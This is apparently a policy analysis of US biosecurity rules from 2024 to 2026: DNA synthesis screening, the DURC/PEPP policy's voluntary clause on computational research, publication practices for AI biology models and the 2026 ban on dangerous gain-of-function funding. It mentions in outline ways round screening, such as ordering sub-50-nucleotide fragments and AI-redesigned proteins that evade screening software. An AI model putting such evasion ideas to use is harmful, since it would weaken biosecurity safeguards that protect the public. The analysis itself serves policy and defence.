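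### From the 2024 framework to the 2026 policy

Parts of the nucleic acid synthesis screening framework were due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, directing agencies to replace the 2024 DURC policy and to revise or replace the framework.

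The new order's aims on screening differed little from the old one's. The passage quoted by EBRC (2025) asks for an approach that encourages suppliers to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, the same three adjectives Biden had used. America's AI Action Plan, released by the White House in July 2025, went further. It called for all institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both sequences and customers, and for enforcement in place of voluntary attestation. It also proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers, and that CAISI help evaluate the most advanced AI systems for national security risks.

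A long wait followed, during which it was hard to tell what the rule was. In a notice on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, ASPR, the federal health preparedness office, said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, published in September 2026, described the framework as already gone. But in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, published on 2 October 2026, the lawyer Ram (2026) treated the change due on 13 October as imminent and complained that the government had still not issued the guidance suppliers needed to judge a sequence by its function.

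The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order. Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan describe the policy in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another grant holder, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from a certified supplier. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

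Suppose a university group with an NIH grant uses an AI model to design a new protein and orders the DNA for it. Verified software checks the sequence. If it flags the order, the software's operator reports it to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve. If the group instead prints the DNA in its own laboratory, the machine must not run any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

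Under the 2024 framework, suppliers vouched for their own compliance. NIST's new role addresses this weakness. It will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test both the software and the suppliers by trying to evade their screening. The penalties are also heavier. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Because the policy links compliance to federal payments, falsely claiming to have complied could also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

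Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) in the newspaper *China Science Daily*. The article describes screening before November as voluntary, which was true for suppliers but leaves out the 2024 funding condition. Endy doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time, and the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

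Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who had urged NIST to require evaluations of biological design tools, also welcomed the policy but thought an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins was more concerned about what the policy does not cover. Scientists can alter a pathogen in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA, and the rules for laboratory machines apply only to new ones. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back old machines but do not have to.

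A more basic limit for AI is that the policy binds DNA suppliers and federally funded buyers but not AI developers. A company that publishes a protein design model has no duty under the policy unless it also buys DNA with federal money. Screening examines one design after a user has decided to make it, and cannot show whether the model that produced the design is dangerous. But it applies to designs from every model, including models that people have downloaded and altered. Tests before release cannot guarantee that coverage. An attacker with private funds can still look for a supplier that does not screen.

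### Bills in Congress

CSET noted in its commentary on Biden's order that a funding condition would not stop a lone attacker who takes no federal money, and that only legislation could require universal screening. Two bipartisan bills would now do some of this. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, supports it. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. It would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, and have the government assess its existing biosecurity powers and begin to fill the gaps. The assessment could in principle cover AI models, but the binding duties would fall on suppliers, and the bill's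 main provisions would not bring back the reports on large models.

The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills early in the session that begins in January 2027. The combined law would cover every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer, whoever the customer is, and Commerce would have a year to write the rules. NIST would test the software against AI-designed sequences. A law would be harder to undo than the November policy, which a later president could rewrite as Trump rewrote Biden's.

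Support for legislation is unusually broad. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, security specialists and the heads of American DNA companies, signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). ChinaTalk notes that the cost falls mainly on the DNA suppliers, so their support is more telling than that of the AI companies. Jason Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains that his company loses orders to competitors that skip the checks, and that a national rule would prevent this. He also prefers one federal law to separate state laws such as California's proposed Assembly Bill 1864.

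Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees two risks in this alliance: that Congress will fail to pass anything, and that the industry will gain too much influence over the rules. She is more optimistic about the rules' reach abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers might adopt American standards without a treaty. Suppliers with no American customers have little such incentive, and ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China.

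## The 2024 US research policy and its voluntary clause on computational work

OSTP was already rewriting the DURC policy when Biden signed his executive order on AI. In September 2023, it had asked the public whether some in silico projects should need a risk assessment and review. The policy it issued in May 2024 addressed such projects in one paragraph of voluntary guidance.

### What the advisory board recommended

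In February 2022 the head of NIH asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to examine the existing policies. One of its tasks was to reconsider the definition of DURC as the life sciences converged with other fields.

In its January 2023 draft report, NSABB (2023) proposed that committees review far more laboratory work. It recommended dropping the list of 15 agents, so that a project involving any human, animal or plant pathogen or toxin could come under review if researchers expected one of the seven effects. It also recommended deleting "directly misapplied" from the definition of DURC, because the phrase might exclude research that posed a significant threat.

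The board did not recommend dual-use review of modelling, bioinformatics and other in silico work "at this time", but said that researchers should be aware of the risks and that the government should keep assessing them. At the NSABB meeting that month, members voted unanimously to accept the report with modifications. According to the minutes, members and public commenters discussed who should identify risky projects, how to avoid delays and how to pay for the extra oversight, but nobody debated computational work. Gigi Gronvall told the board that asking researchers whether they could reasonably expect a virus to become transmissible was too subjective and assumed an unrealistic amount of knowledge. Her objection also applies to AI, since developers have even less information for predicting what an untrained model will be able to do.

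The final report followed in March. According to OSTP's summary in the Federal Register (2023), the board recommended continued assessment of in silico methods to inform later decisions about the policies' scope. It set no date for those decisions.

### The 2023 consultation

OSTP reopened the question that September by asking whether some in silico research should require review. It offered a possible definition with two parts. The first would cover projects that researchers could reasonably anticipate would produce a model to "directly enable the predictive design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen, or of a new pathogen or toxin covered by the policy, that someone could then build. The second would cover datasets linking genetic or protein sequences to measured pathogenic functions, if they were good enough to develop such a model. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed restricting this kind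 of functional data in 2026.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, supported OSTP's category for models in *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023). It pointed out that a single neural network could now model a wide range of biological molecules, and that language models were making such tools easier to use. Beyond review, it wanted the government to specify which computational tools should have limits on public access and to reconsider whether developers should publish the best biological design tools openly. Because the field was moving quickly, it also suggested that NSABB study the subject or that the government hold a regular workshop with industry and academics.

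MITRE (2023), a non-profit company that runs research centres for the federal government, accepted that a limited number of in silico studies might need oversight, but recommended a separate policy process instead of the DURC policy. It argued that many developers of AI tools were private companies without federal research grants, so the policy might not cover them, and that these companies had no equivalent of a university review board. It also said there was no baseline understanding of what counted as risky computational work.

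MITRE's other argument was that computation can replace dangerous experiments. A simulation cannot leak from a laboratory, and an overly broad rule could hold back research into how Covid-19 strains might evolve to evade vaccines. This is a good reason to keep the rule narrow, though it applies more to accidents than to deliberate misuse, since anyone can access a published prediction.

The University of California warned in *UC Comments on OSTP's RFI on Proposed Changes to DURC and P3CO* that a broad risk-based policy could slow in silico, vaccine and surveillance research, and asked OSTP to keep a clear list. COGR, an association of research universities, objected to assessing an unlimited range of agents and thought the burden would outweigh the benefit of combining two review processes into one.

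### The two binding categories

The U.S. government divided the research covered by its May 2024 policy into two categories.

Category 1 succeeded the old DURC review. It kept a list of agents, as the University of California had wanted, but made it much longer. The list includes all the select agents and toxins, every pathogen in NIH's highest risk group, and most of those in the group below, with exceptions such as HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium. The seven effects became nine "experimental outcomes", including the production of a novel toxin. A project belongs in Category 1 if it involves a listed agent and one of these outcomes and also meets the definition of DURC. OSTP removed "directly" from that definition, as NSABB had advised, and replaced it with a test of whether someone could misapply the results with "no, or only minor, modification".

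Category 2 covers research expected to create, use or transfer a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP). A PEPP is a pathogen that experiments have made more transmissible, more virulent or better able to overcome existing immunity, so that it may pose a significant threat to public health or national security. The category also covers extinct or eradicated pandemic pathogens, such as smallpox. It has no list of starting organisms, because researchers might turn a fairly harmless virus into a dangerous one. A project that qualifies for both categories goes into Category 2.

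In both categories, the researcher flags the project in the grant proposal. As under the 2014 policy, the university's committee then reviews it and drafts a risk mitigation plan for the agency to approve. The agency must also decide that the benefits justify the risks before the experiments can begin. For a Category 2 project, a department-level panel must also find that no equally effective and less risky method could answer the same question. Researchers who discover partway through a project that it may belong in either category must stop and report it.

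### What the computational clause left out

The policy addresses computational research in section 6.2.2, within a part on research outside its scope. The government "encourages institutional oversight of in silico research, regardless of funding source", when the work could lead to dual-use models "directly enabling the design of a PEPP or a novel biological agent or toxin". The section lists AI among the methods that may contribute to dual-use knowledge. The institution would assess the risks and benefits, decide whether the research should proceed, and write a risk mitigation plan "as appropriate".

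| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Computational work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report a project | The researcher | The researcher | Nobody |
| Attestation | The university certifies compliance when it seeks funding, and gives a formal assurance every year | Same as Category 1 | None |
| Who approves the work | The funding agency | The funding agency, after a department-level review | The university, if it chooses to review the work |
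| Progress reports to the agency | Yearly | Twice a year | None |
| Penalty for ignoring the rules | Loss of current or future federal funding for life-sciences research | Same as Category 1 | None |

The clause therefore includes the local committee and the plan, the parts of DURC review that depend most on a university's goodwill, but omits the funder's approval that makes them enforceable. It extends to privately funded research, "regardless of funding source", only because compliance is optional. For the binding categories, agencies could impose duties on a university's privately funded work only where they had legal authority.

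OSTP also dropped the second part of its 2023 definition, so a project that only produces a dataset no longer qualifies for review, even if the data would be ideal for training a dangerous model. Datasets appear only in the advice on risk mitigation plans, which should address how researchers share them.

Category 2's requirement to look for safer methods makes the gap more important. A virologist who wants to know which mutations would help a virus escape immunity may have to consider a computer model before making any mutants. Using a model reduces the danger of an accident, as MITRE pointed out, but it also moves the work from the most heavily supervised kind of research to one where supervision is optional.

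### Reviewing RFdiffusion under the clause

David Baker's group at the University of Washington published the protein design model RFdiffusion in 2023. If the group had instead proposed it in late 2025, and the university had decided to follow the clause, a committee would have had to work out a lot for itself.

Before a committee could review a computational project, someone would have to report it. A virologist working with a listed pathogen must do so, but the clause doesn't require this of a group writing software. The university would have to make its own reporting rule, perhaps using a questionnaire. The Institute for Progress had recommended one for pathogen research, modelled on the Dutch biosecurity office's Dual-Use Quickscan.

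The committee would then have to decide whether the clause applied to RFdiffusion at all. For laboratory research, the policy requires that experts expect an outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which rules out results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. OSTP had used the same standard in its 2023 definition for models. The final clause requires only that the research "could result in" a worrying model, and OSTP gives no threshold. "Could" is even vaguer than "non-trivial", which MITRE had already complained was too vague to produce consistent decisions.

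RFdiffusion designs individual proteins rather than whole viruses, so the committee could probably rule out a PEPP. It would be harder to decide whether the tool enables the design of a novel toxin. The policy's list of definitions does not include "toxin", but a new protein that blocks something essential in the human body would presumably count. The National Academies committee thought that existing AI tools could design toxins.

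The answer may then depend on the word "directly", which OSTP had just removed from the definition of DURC. RFdiffusion produces only a protein's shape, so the user still needs ProteinMPNN or a similar program to find the sequence, and a laboratory to make and test the protein. One committee could decide that RFdiffusion is too many steps from a working toxin to directly enable its design. Another could decide that it does directly enable the design, because the second program is free and protein designers routinely use the two together. Two universities could therefore treat the same software in opposite ways, since the first reading would exclude most protein design models and the second would include most of them.

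The term "novel biological agent" causes the reverse problem for models that generate genomes. The policy defines a biological agent as a microorganism, or part of one, that can cause death or disease in a human, animal, plant or "another living organism". Bacteriophages meet this definition because they kill bacteria. Read literally, the clause would cover a model that designs phages to treat infections, which its drafters probably did not intend.

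If the committee decided that the clause applied, it would weigh the model's benefits, such as new medicines, against its risks. The clause does not mention testing the finished model, and the committee might not have the expertise to ask for it. Like its predecessors, the policy does not require the committee to include a member who understands machine learning, though the university could add one for the review.

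The most important decision would be whether to publish RFdiffusion's weights. Under the clause, the plan should consider how to share "research results and datasets related to the biological agents or toxins under study". RFdiffusion is a general tool that is not tied to a particular agent, and the clause does not mention model weights or code. The committee could treat the weights as a research result, but a group that wanted to publish them could easily object on either ground. At the National Academies workshop on in silico research, many participants stressed the benefits of sharing data and tools openly. Several also thought that in silico models could enable capabilities equal to or greater than those the DURC and PEPP rules addressed. The clause gives a committee no method for choosing between these considerations.

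If the group ignored the committee's advice, the university could discipline its staff, but the policy gives the funding agency no role. The agency might not know that a review had taken place.

The binding rules might not apply once the work moves into the laboratory, either. MITRE expected in silico studies to come under the policy at that point, and a designed virus that might cause a pandemic would, because Category 2 is not limited to listed agents. But Category 1 applies only to research with listed agents or toxins. If the group made a harmful protein unlike anything on the list, the work would probably remain outside Category 1, even though producing a novel toxin is one of the nine outcomes. The policy only encourages universities to oversee research with unlisted toxins.

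### Whether universities would volunteer

NSABB found that some institutions had already gone beyond the rules by extending DURC review to all their pathogen research, although this added to their workload. Applying the computational clause would mean asking the biosafety specialists who reviewed those additional organisms to judge software.

Institutions' resources also varied widely. MITRE noted that some had whole departments with expertise in pathogens and biosecurity, while others had one person overseeing all research. It said that institutions received no funding for this kind of work and predicted that they would raise their overhead charges if it grew. A small biosafety office with a much longer list of agents to review had good reason to put the voluntary clause last. Comments from COGR and the University of California also suggest that many universities would have seen the clause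 as one more burden.

The policy allowed a year for preparation and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed agencies to revise or replace it. The order did not cancel the 2024 policy, and a policy on dangerous gain-of-function research formally replaced it only in July 2026. During those 14 months, universities were free to ignore the clause on computational work, and they knew that the policy would change.

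In August 2024 the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could assess how the convergence of AI and the life sciences affected biosecurity, or wait and see how agencies carried out the new policy. Agencies were later ordered to revise or replace that policy, so waiting would have taught Congress little about the 2024 rules. In September 2025, when that order was already in place, Sebastian Rivera proposed adding a binding definition of in silico pathogen research to the same DURC policy.

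The government also had no routine way to learn whether the clause had worked. Agencies had to report each year on the Category 1 and Category 2 research they funded, but universities did not have to report how many computational projects they had reviewed.

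## The 2024 US memorandum and the publication of computational biology

Under the 2024 DURC policy, a university committee that volunteered to review a model like RFdiffusion had no criteria for deciding whether the developers should publish its weights. In October 2024, five months after OSTP issued that policy, President Biden ordered two pieces of work that could have supplied some. Much of his national security memorandum on AI concerned how the military and intelligence agencies should use the technology, but in a short passage on biological and chemical risks he told the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of basic research, to bring universities and publishers together, and three White House offices to write guidance on in silico research.

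### What Biden asked for

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave NSF 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to "seek to convene" research institutions and scientific publishers to develop voluntary practices and standards for publishing computational models, datasets and methods in biology and chemistry. These would apply to work that could contribute to "knowledge, information, technologies, and products" that people could misuse to cause harm.

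Those four nouns come from the definition of DURC, but without its requirements that the misuse be reasonably foreseeable and the harm significant. The omission would have been a serious flaw in a binding rule, but because compliance is voluntary, it mostly leaves publishers to work out which papers the practices cover. The inclusion of chemistry was also new, since DURC covers only the life sciences.

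The guidance on in silico research was due within 540 days, by 17 April 2026. OSTP, the National Security Council staff and the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy had to promote the benefits of such research, reduce its risks and draw on the 2024 DURC policy. This guidance mattered more to a university committee because it could have covered a whole project, not only its publication. For example, it could have explained when a protein design model "directly" enables someone to design a toxin.

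The memorandum's other biology tasks concerned the government's own work. The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute had to plan classified tests of whether AI models could help create chemical or biological threats. Several agencies had to support tools for screening in silico research, DNA orders and requests to automated laboratories. Federal agencies, but not universities or companies, had to follow the AI Safety Institute's guidance, "as appropriate and feasible", when they trained a model largely on biological or chemical data and released it to the public.

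### What became of the two tasks

On 3 and 4 April 2025, less than three weeks before NSF's deadline, the National Academies held an NSF-funded workshop on the benefits and risks of publishing in silico studies of biological agents and organisms. The National Academies published the proceedings as *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). The workshop's sponsor, date and subject suggest that it was probably how NSF carried out the task, although one of the chairs gave the 2024 DURC policy as the background in his opening remarks.

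The memorandum required NSF only to seek a meeting, and the meeting took place. It was supposed to produce voluntary practices, but the participants did not write any standards. The proceedings record what individuals said, and most participants suggested that an authoritative working group should write a framework for handling hazardous information. No standards appear to have followed.

The guidance on in silico research also does not appear to have been published. The DURC policy was supposed to inform it, but in May 2025 agencies were ordered to replace that policy, and the replacement came three months after the guidance was due.

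Biden issued the memorandum to fulfil part of his 2023 executive order on AI, and it remained in force after Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Trump rescinded the memorandum, along with any "associated guidance", on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). If the three offices had met their deadline, their guidance might have been in effect for seven weeks.

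Trump's replacement for Biden's memorandum aims to get AI systems to the armed forces and intelligence agencies quickly, and it contains no task on biology. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), Biden's memorandum had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. Both complaints concern the government's own use of AI. The biology tasks seem to have been dropped as a side effect, without any stated objection to them.

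### Who took part, and what they meant by publishing

The workshop had 250 participants, in person and online, from government, industry, universities, charities and scientific publishing. Valda Vinson of the journal *Science* and Alex John London of Carnegie Mellon University chaired it. The speakers included Gigi Gronvall, Lynda Stuart, Sara Del Valle, Jaspreet Pannu and several people who run the places where computational biologists share their work, among them Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a research data repository, and Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press.

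London asked participants to consider every way research gets out, intentionally or not, including journal articles, preprints, code repositories, sites that host models, online access to a model, conference talks and social media posts. DURC committees are used to work such as virology papers, whose methods a reader must understand and repeat in a laboratory. If a computational group publishes its code and weights, the reader can run them, and the accompanying article may be the least useful part to an attacker. Some researchers never send an article to a journal, and several participants observed that scientists in industry have little reason to, so rules for journals would miss much of their work.

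Sean Ekins, who owns Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, described how, for a conference talk, he and his colleagues used their AI drug-discovery model to design molecules with properties similar to known toxins, such as the nerve agent VX. They later wrote an article about the exercise. According to the National Academies, reviewers and others tried to limit what it revealed, but it went online by mistake and anyone could read it for a month. People then contacted Ekins hoping to use the technology to design chemical weapons, and he refused.

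Ekins had no training in dual-use research, and as the owner of the company he had nobody above him to ask. He thought he would probably not have published if he had foreseen the consequences. DURC review would not have caught the project either, because it was chemistry done on a computer. The case is a good argument for including chemistry, as Biden had, and for reaching researchers long before they submit a paper.

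### Options for sharing

Vinson explained that journal editors make exceptions to their data and code release rules for private information, such as patients' records, and for biosecurity, but that they decide the biosecurity cases one at a time and lack "a good general solution".

Participants discussed tiered access more than any other option. Under this approach, fewer people would have access to the more dangerous parts of a project. Vinson and Pannu reported that a group discussing molecules and proteins thought funders could require researchers to sort their work by risk, and that repositories might need money for secure storage. Several participants also suggested reversing the usual order, so that access is limited at first and widens as people assess the risks.

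Other suggestions would create records for reviewers. Researchers might register a computational project before starting it, with a short risk assessment even when the risk looks low. An institutional committee like those for laboratory research, or a new outside body, could oversee the register. Developers could publish "model cards", short documents describing how they built a model, what data they used and what it can do. Participants also proposed a list of "capabilities of concern" resembling the DURC categories, similar to what Pannu and colleagues published in 2025. A group drawn from several federal agencies could advise on borderline projects, so that each journal or university did not have to reach its own view.

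Gibson raised a problem that none of these measures solves. Scientists may decide years after a dataset is made public that it is dangerous, and nobody can withdraw the copies. She wondered whether a repository could add a warning to the dataset's description. This would help careful scientists, but it would also point everyone else to the dangerous files.

Although Biden had asked only about publication, participants repeatedly raised earlier stages of research. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan and an original member of NSABB, called the publication stage "way too late" to stop anything. Sever wanted funders and researchers to discuss the risks while they were still planning a project. Hopkins and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2024.

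Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has already tried something like the review that OSTP encouraged in its 2024 clause. Jim Brase of Livermore said that the laboratory was extending its DURC and PEPP reviews to computational research. Most of its projects mix computing with experiments, and staff decide daily which data and models to release, often with outside partners. Brase said "We definitely do not have the tools that we need" to make those decisions consistently, and that the laboratory lacked the policies too. A university with one biosafety officer is unlikely to do better than a national laboratory with its own biodefence programme.

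### Disagreements about open science

Most participants valued openness, but they disagreed about whether it should remain the default. Feilim Mac Gabhann, of Johns Hopkins and the journal *PLOS Computational Biology*, described it as a core principle of computational science and said that 98% of published studies share their code. Sharing code lets others check the work and build on it. Imperiale questioned whether total openness should always be the goal. He thought the balance of risks and benefits had shifted because dangerous biology has become cheaper and more people can do it. He pointed out that scientists already control access to data about patients and volunteers, but admitted he didn't know how an equivalent system for biosecurity would work.

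Gronvall stressed the drawbacks of restrictions. During the Cold War, when officials feared that American physics was helping Soviet missile builders, a National Academies committee concluded that open scientific achievement would make the country safer than secrecy would. She also blamed barriers to research for how little scientists know about the H5N1 influenza virus now circulating in birds and cows. Her influenza example is better evidence against limits on doing research than against limits on publishing it. The Cold War precedent is also less reassuring if Imperiale is right, because building a missile required the resources of a government, while misusing a biological model might eventually require far fewer.

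Participants also disagreed about whether tiered access could work. Brase doubted it. A dataset might be released in stages, but he thought a person either has a biological design system or doesn't, and that developers lose control of it once one outsider gets a copy. Gibson thought tiered access would be fairly easy to set up technically. They were probably thinking of different things, since Gibson runs a data repository and Brase was talking about design systems. A repository can publish a summary and withhold the measurements, whereas a partial set of model weights is of little use.

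Steinn Sigurðsson, who helps run a preprint server that receives about 20,000 papers a month, was more pessimistic. He accepted that restrictions are sometimes necessary but thought they were usually futile, because technology moves so fast that they only delay the spread of information. Removing a paper can also draw attention to it, so he thought it was sometimes safer to leave it up. Diane DiEuliis of the National Defense University argued that a series of small obstacles can discourage an attacker even if none of them would stop a determined one. She considered the approach successful so far, though this is hard to test because nobody can count the attacks that people gave up on. Delay can also be useful if somebody uses the time to build a defence.

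Participants did not settle who should be responsible. Many thought researchers could make more of the decisions about sharing. Gibson objected that designing and running a tiered system should not be researchers' job. Imperiale said researchers know their own work best but are optimistic about it, and that he had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention until he joined NSABB. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which both funds and builds biological AI models, thought builders could judge a model better than funders could. Brase expected government funders to ask research institutions for advice. Each group had a plausible reason to leave the decision to another, and a voluntary standard does little to prevent that.

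### Managed access to one paper's data and code

During these discussions, *Science* had to decide how to handle a paper reporting the experiment in which some AI-redesigned proteins evaded DNA suppliers' screening software. Horvitz writes in *The Paraphrase Project* that he, Wittmann and colleagues worked with four suppliers to test and improve the software.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, explained in the company's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) how the team handled the results. The team borrowed a practice from computer security, in which people who discover a flaw keep it secret until a fix is available. The team worked confidentially with suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers for ten months, and delayed public disclosure until suppliers had widely adopted the fixes. It also consulted government agencies and outside experts about what to publish. Some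 urged full transparency so that other scientists could reproduce and extend the work, while others urged restraint.

*Science* rejected the team's first version because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team had withheld details to keep attackers from reproducing the designs. *Science* accepted the paper after the team arranged for qualified readers to obtain the missing material. The editors Horvitz thanked included Vinson, who had chaired the workshop.

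The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, now controls that material. The research team sorted the data and code into several tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries, through sensitive technical data, to the most critical software. A researcher at another university who wants to repeat the experiment, for example to test new screening software, applies to IBBIS and states her identity, her employer and what she intends to do. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether she is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. If the committee approves her request, she signs an agreement written for her case, which includes a promise not to disclose what she receives.

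Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews in perpetuity, following the model of a long-term study of AI at Stanford University that is funded for as long as the university exists. If IBBIS closes, a trusted organisation will take over. IBBIS can also release the material when the risk has subsided, though Horvitz did not describe how anyone would judge that.

Horvitz offered the arrangement as a model for DURC in any discipline, but his team had some unusual advantages. Suppliers could repair the flaw before anyone read about it, whereas nobody can issue an equivalent repair for a model that helps to design a toxin. Microsoft could also afford an endowment, unlike a university group finishing a three-year grant. The protein design tools in the experiment were open source, so managed access protects the team's method and results but would not stop a skilled group from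 working out something similar. Brase objects that an approved researcher could also leak what she receives, although a researcher who did so would be breaking an agreement under her own name.

### What came from DURC and what was new

The decisions by Wittmann and colleagues closely resemble the communication part of a DURC risk mitigation plan. They held back the most sensitive material, waited for the fixes before publishing, and limited access to approved applicants. Their provision for later release also has a parallel in DURC review, where a project can lose its DURC status as scientists learn more.

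Unlike in DURC review, no university committee or funding agency had to approve the plan, because a company had carried out a computational experiment that the DURC policies did not require anyone to review. The team chose to consult government agencies, and the pressure came from a journal, which refused a paper that nobody could check. A DURC committee's work normally ends once it has decided what a paper will contain, but IBBIS has to vet individual readers for as long as the material remains sensitive, which is why the arrangement needed an endowment.

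IBBIS mainly had to control data and code, both of which the NSF task covered. The task also covered models, but Wittmann and colleagues used models developed by others. A new model is harder to control if scientists expect to download it.

One way round this is to let everyone use a model but restrict what they can ask of it. Users of the Biohub Platform, which gives scientists access to biological AI models, must fill in a form if they want to work with restricted keywords or sequences. Approval may take up to 30 days, according to Biohub's *Request for Research Access*. This provides the middle ground that Brase thought a design system lacked, since users can still do ordinary work. Like other forms of managed access, it means giving up open weights. A month's wait would also be long for a group that needed to study a restricted virus during an outbreak.

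## The 2026 US policy and its treatment of computational research

In July 2026 the US government replaced its 2024 policy, dropping the clause that had encouraged universities to review models like RFdiffusion. The new policy is much stricter about laboratory work. Its requirements for purely computational work look lighter, though the wording leaves some doubt.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. Trump had ordered a replacement for the previous policy in May 2025 and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research in the meantime. NIH stopped accepting applications for such research and gave grant holders until 30 June 2025 to check their existing projects (NIH, 2025). A month later, ASM (2025), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, wrote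 to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations to protest that dozens of suspended grants included work essential to public health.

### From supervision to a ban

Under the earlier policies, most DURC could go ahead with a risk mitigation plan. Federal agencies may no longer fund DGOF research, in the United States or abroad. OSTP's definition covers work on a biological agent that is intended to produce one of seven outcomes, does produce it or has a substantial risk of producing it, and that could have "significant negative societal consequences". A project that only "could potentially" lead to such an outcome counts as potential DGOF research. An agency may fund such a project after a new government-wide body has reviewed it to check that it is not DGOF research and has made a recommendation.

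The seven outcomes closely follow the seven effects in the 2014 policy, but OSTP removed the exception for experiments that have a clinical or agricultural reason to weaken a vaccine's protection. In a footnote, it tells reviewers to weigh any contribution to medicines and vaccines against the possible harm. Another footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. OSTP also dropped the production of a novel toxin, which the 2024 policy had included.

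In 2016, the virologist who wanted to study how avian influenza might become resistant to a new drug could have made the resistant virus under a plan written by her university. Now she probably could not do the experiment with federal money, because making an agent resistant to a useful treatment is one of the seven outcomes, and a resistant strain of that virus could clearly have serious consequences. Her best chance would be to redesign the experiment, perhaps with a harmless substitute virus.

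The risk mitigation plan therefore now lists the modifications that will keep a project from becoming DGOF research. OSTP added that the plan is not a way to carry out DGOF or potential DGOF research. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that agencies may fund potential DGOF research after review. Presumably the plan is meant to remove whatever made the project potentially dangerous.

The ban applies only to federal funding. OSTP acknowledged in a footnote that stopping all such research would require legislation. A university with federal life-sciences funding must report annually any DGOF or potential DGOF research funded by other sources, but it does not have to stop that research. OSTP strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to set up equivalent oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect their future eligibility for federal funding.

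### Judging consequences instead of checking a list

OSTP described the 2026 policy as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one, but that shift had begun with the 2024 policy. ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024), which summarises a *New York Times* report, described the 2024 policy as replacing a short list with broad categories. One of that policy's two categories still depended on a long list of agents, whereas the 2026 policy has no list. UCLA (2026) told its researchers that the new policy applies to all biological agents used in the life sciences.

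The policy defines a biological agent broadly, to include any microorganism that can spoil food, water or equipment or, as under the 2024 policy, harm any living organism. Ordinary microbiology therefore avoids review mainly because it does not meet the test of societal consequences. OSTP gave examples of these consequences, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or trade losses for an important farm product, but no figures. It interpreted "has the potential" to mean a non-trivial likelihood, as in the 2024 policy. It did not explain "could potentially result in", the phrase used in the definition of potential DGOF research, but reviewers will probably apply the same standard.

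Under the test, significant consequences can include an "information hazard", meaning harm that comes from knowledge itself. This is especially relevant to AI because computer models produce only information.

### Attestations, audits and penalties

Before a scientist applies for federal life-sciences funding, she must decide whether her project is DGOF or potential DGOF research and sign an attestation. An official at her university certifies the application. If the project might fall into either category, she and the institutional review entity (IRE) analyse its risks and benefits before she applies. If the agency is interested in funding the project, she and the IRE write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan, which the agency sends to the new review body. The body should answer within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 for urgent work related to a declared emergency or national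 security. The agency then makes the decision. Under the 2014 policy, the local committee decided whether a project was DURC. Much of that committee's authority has now moved to the federal government.

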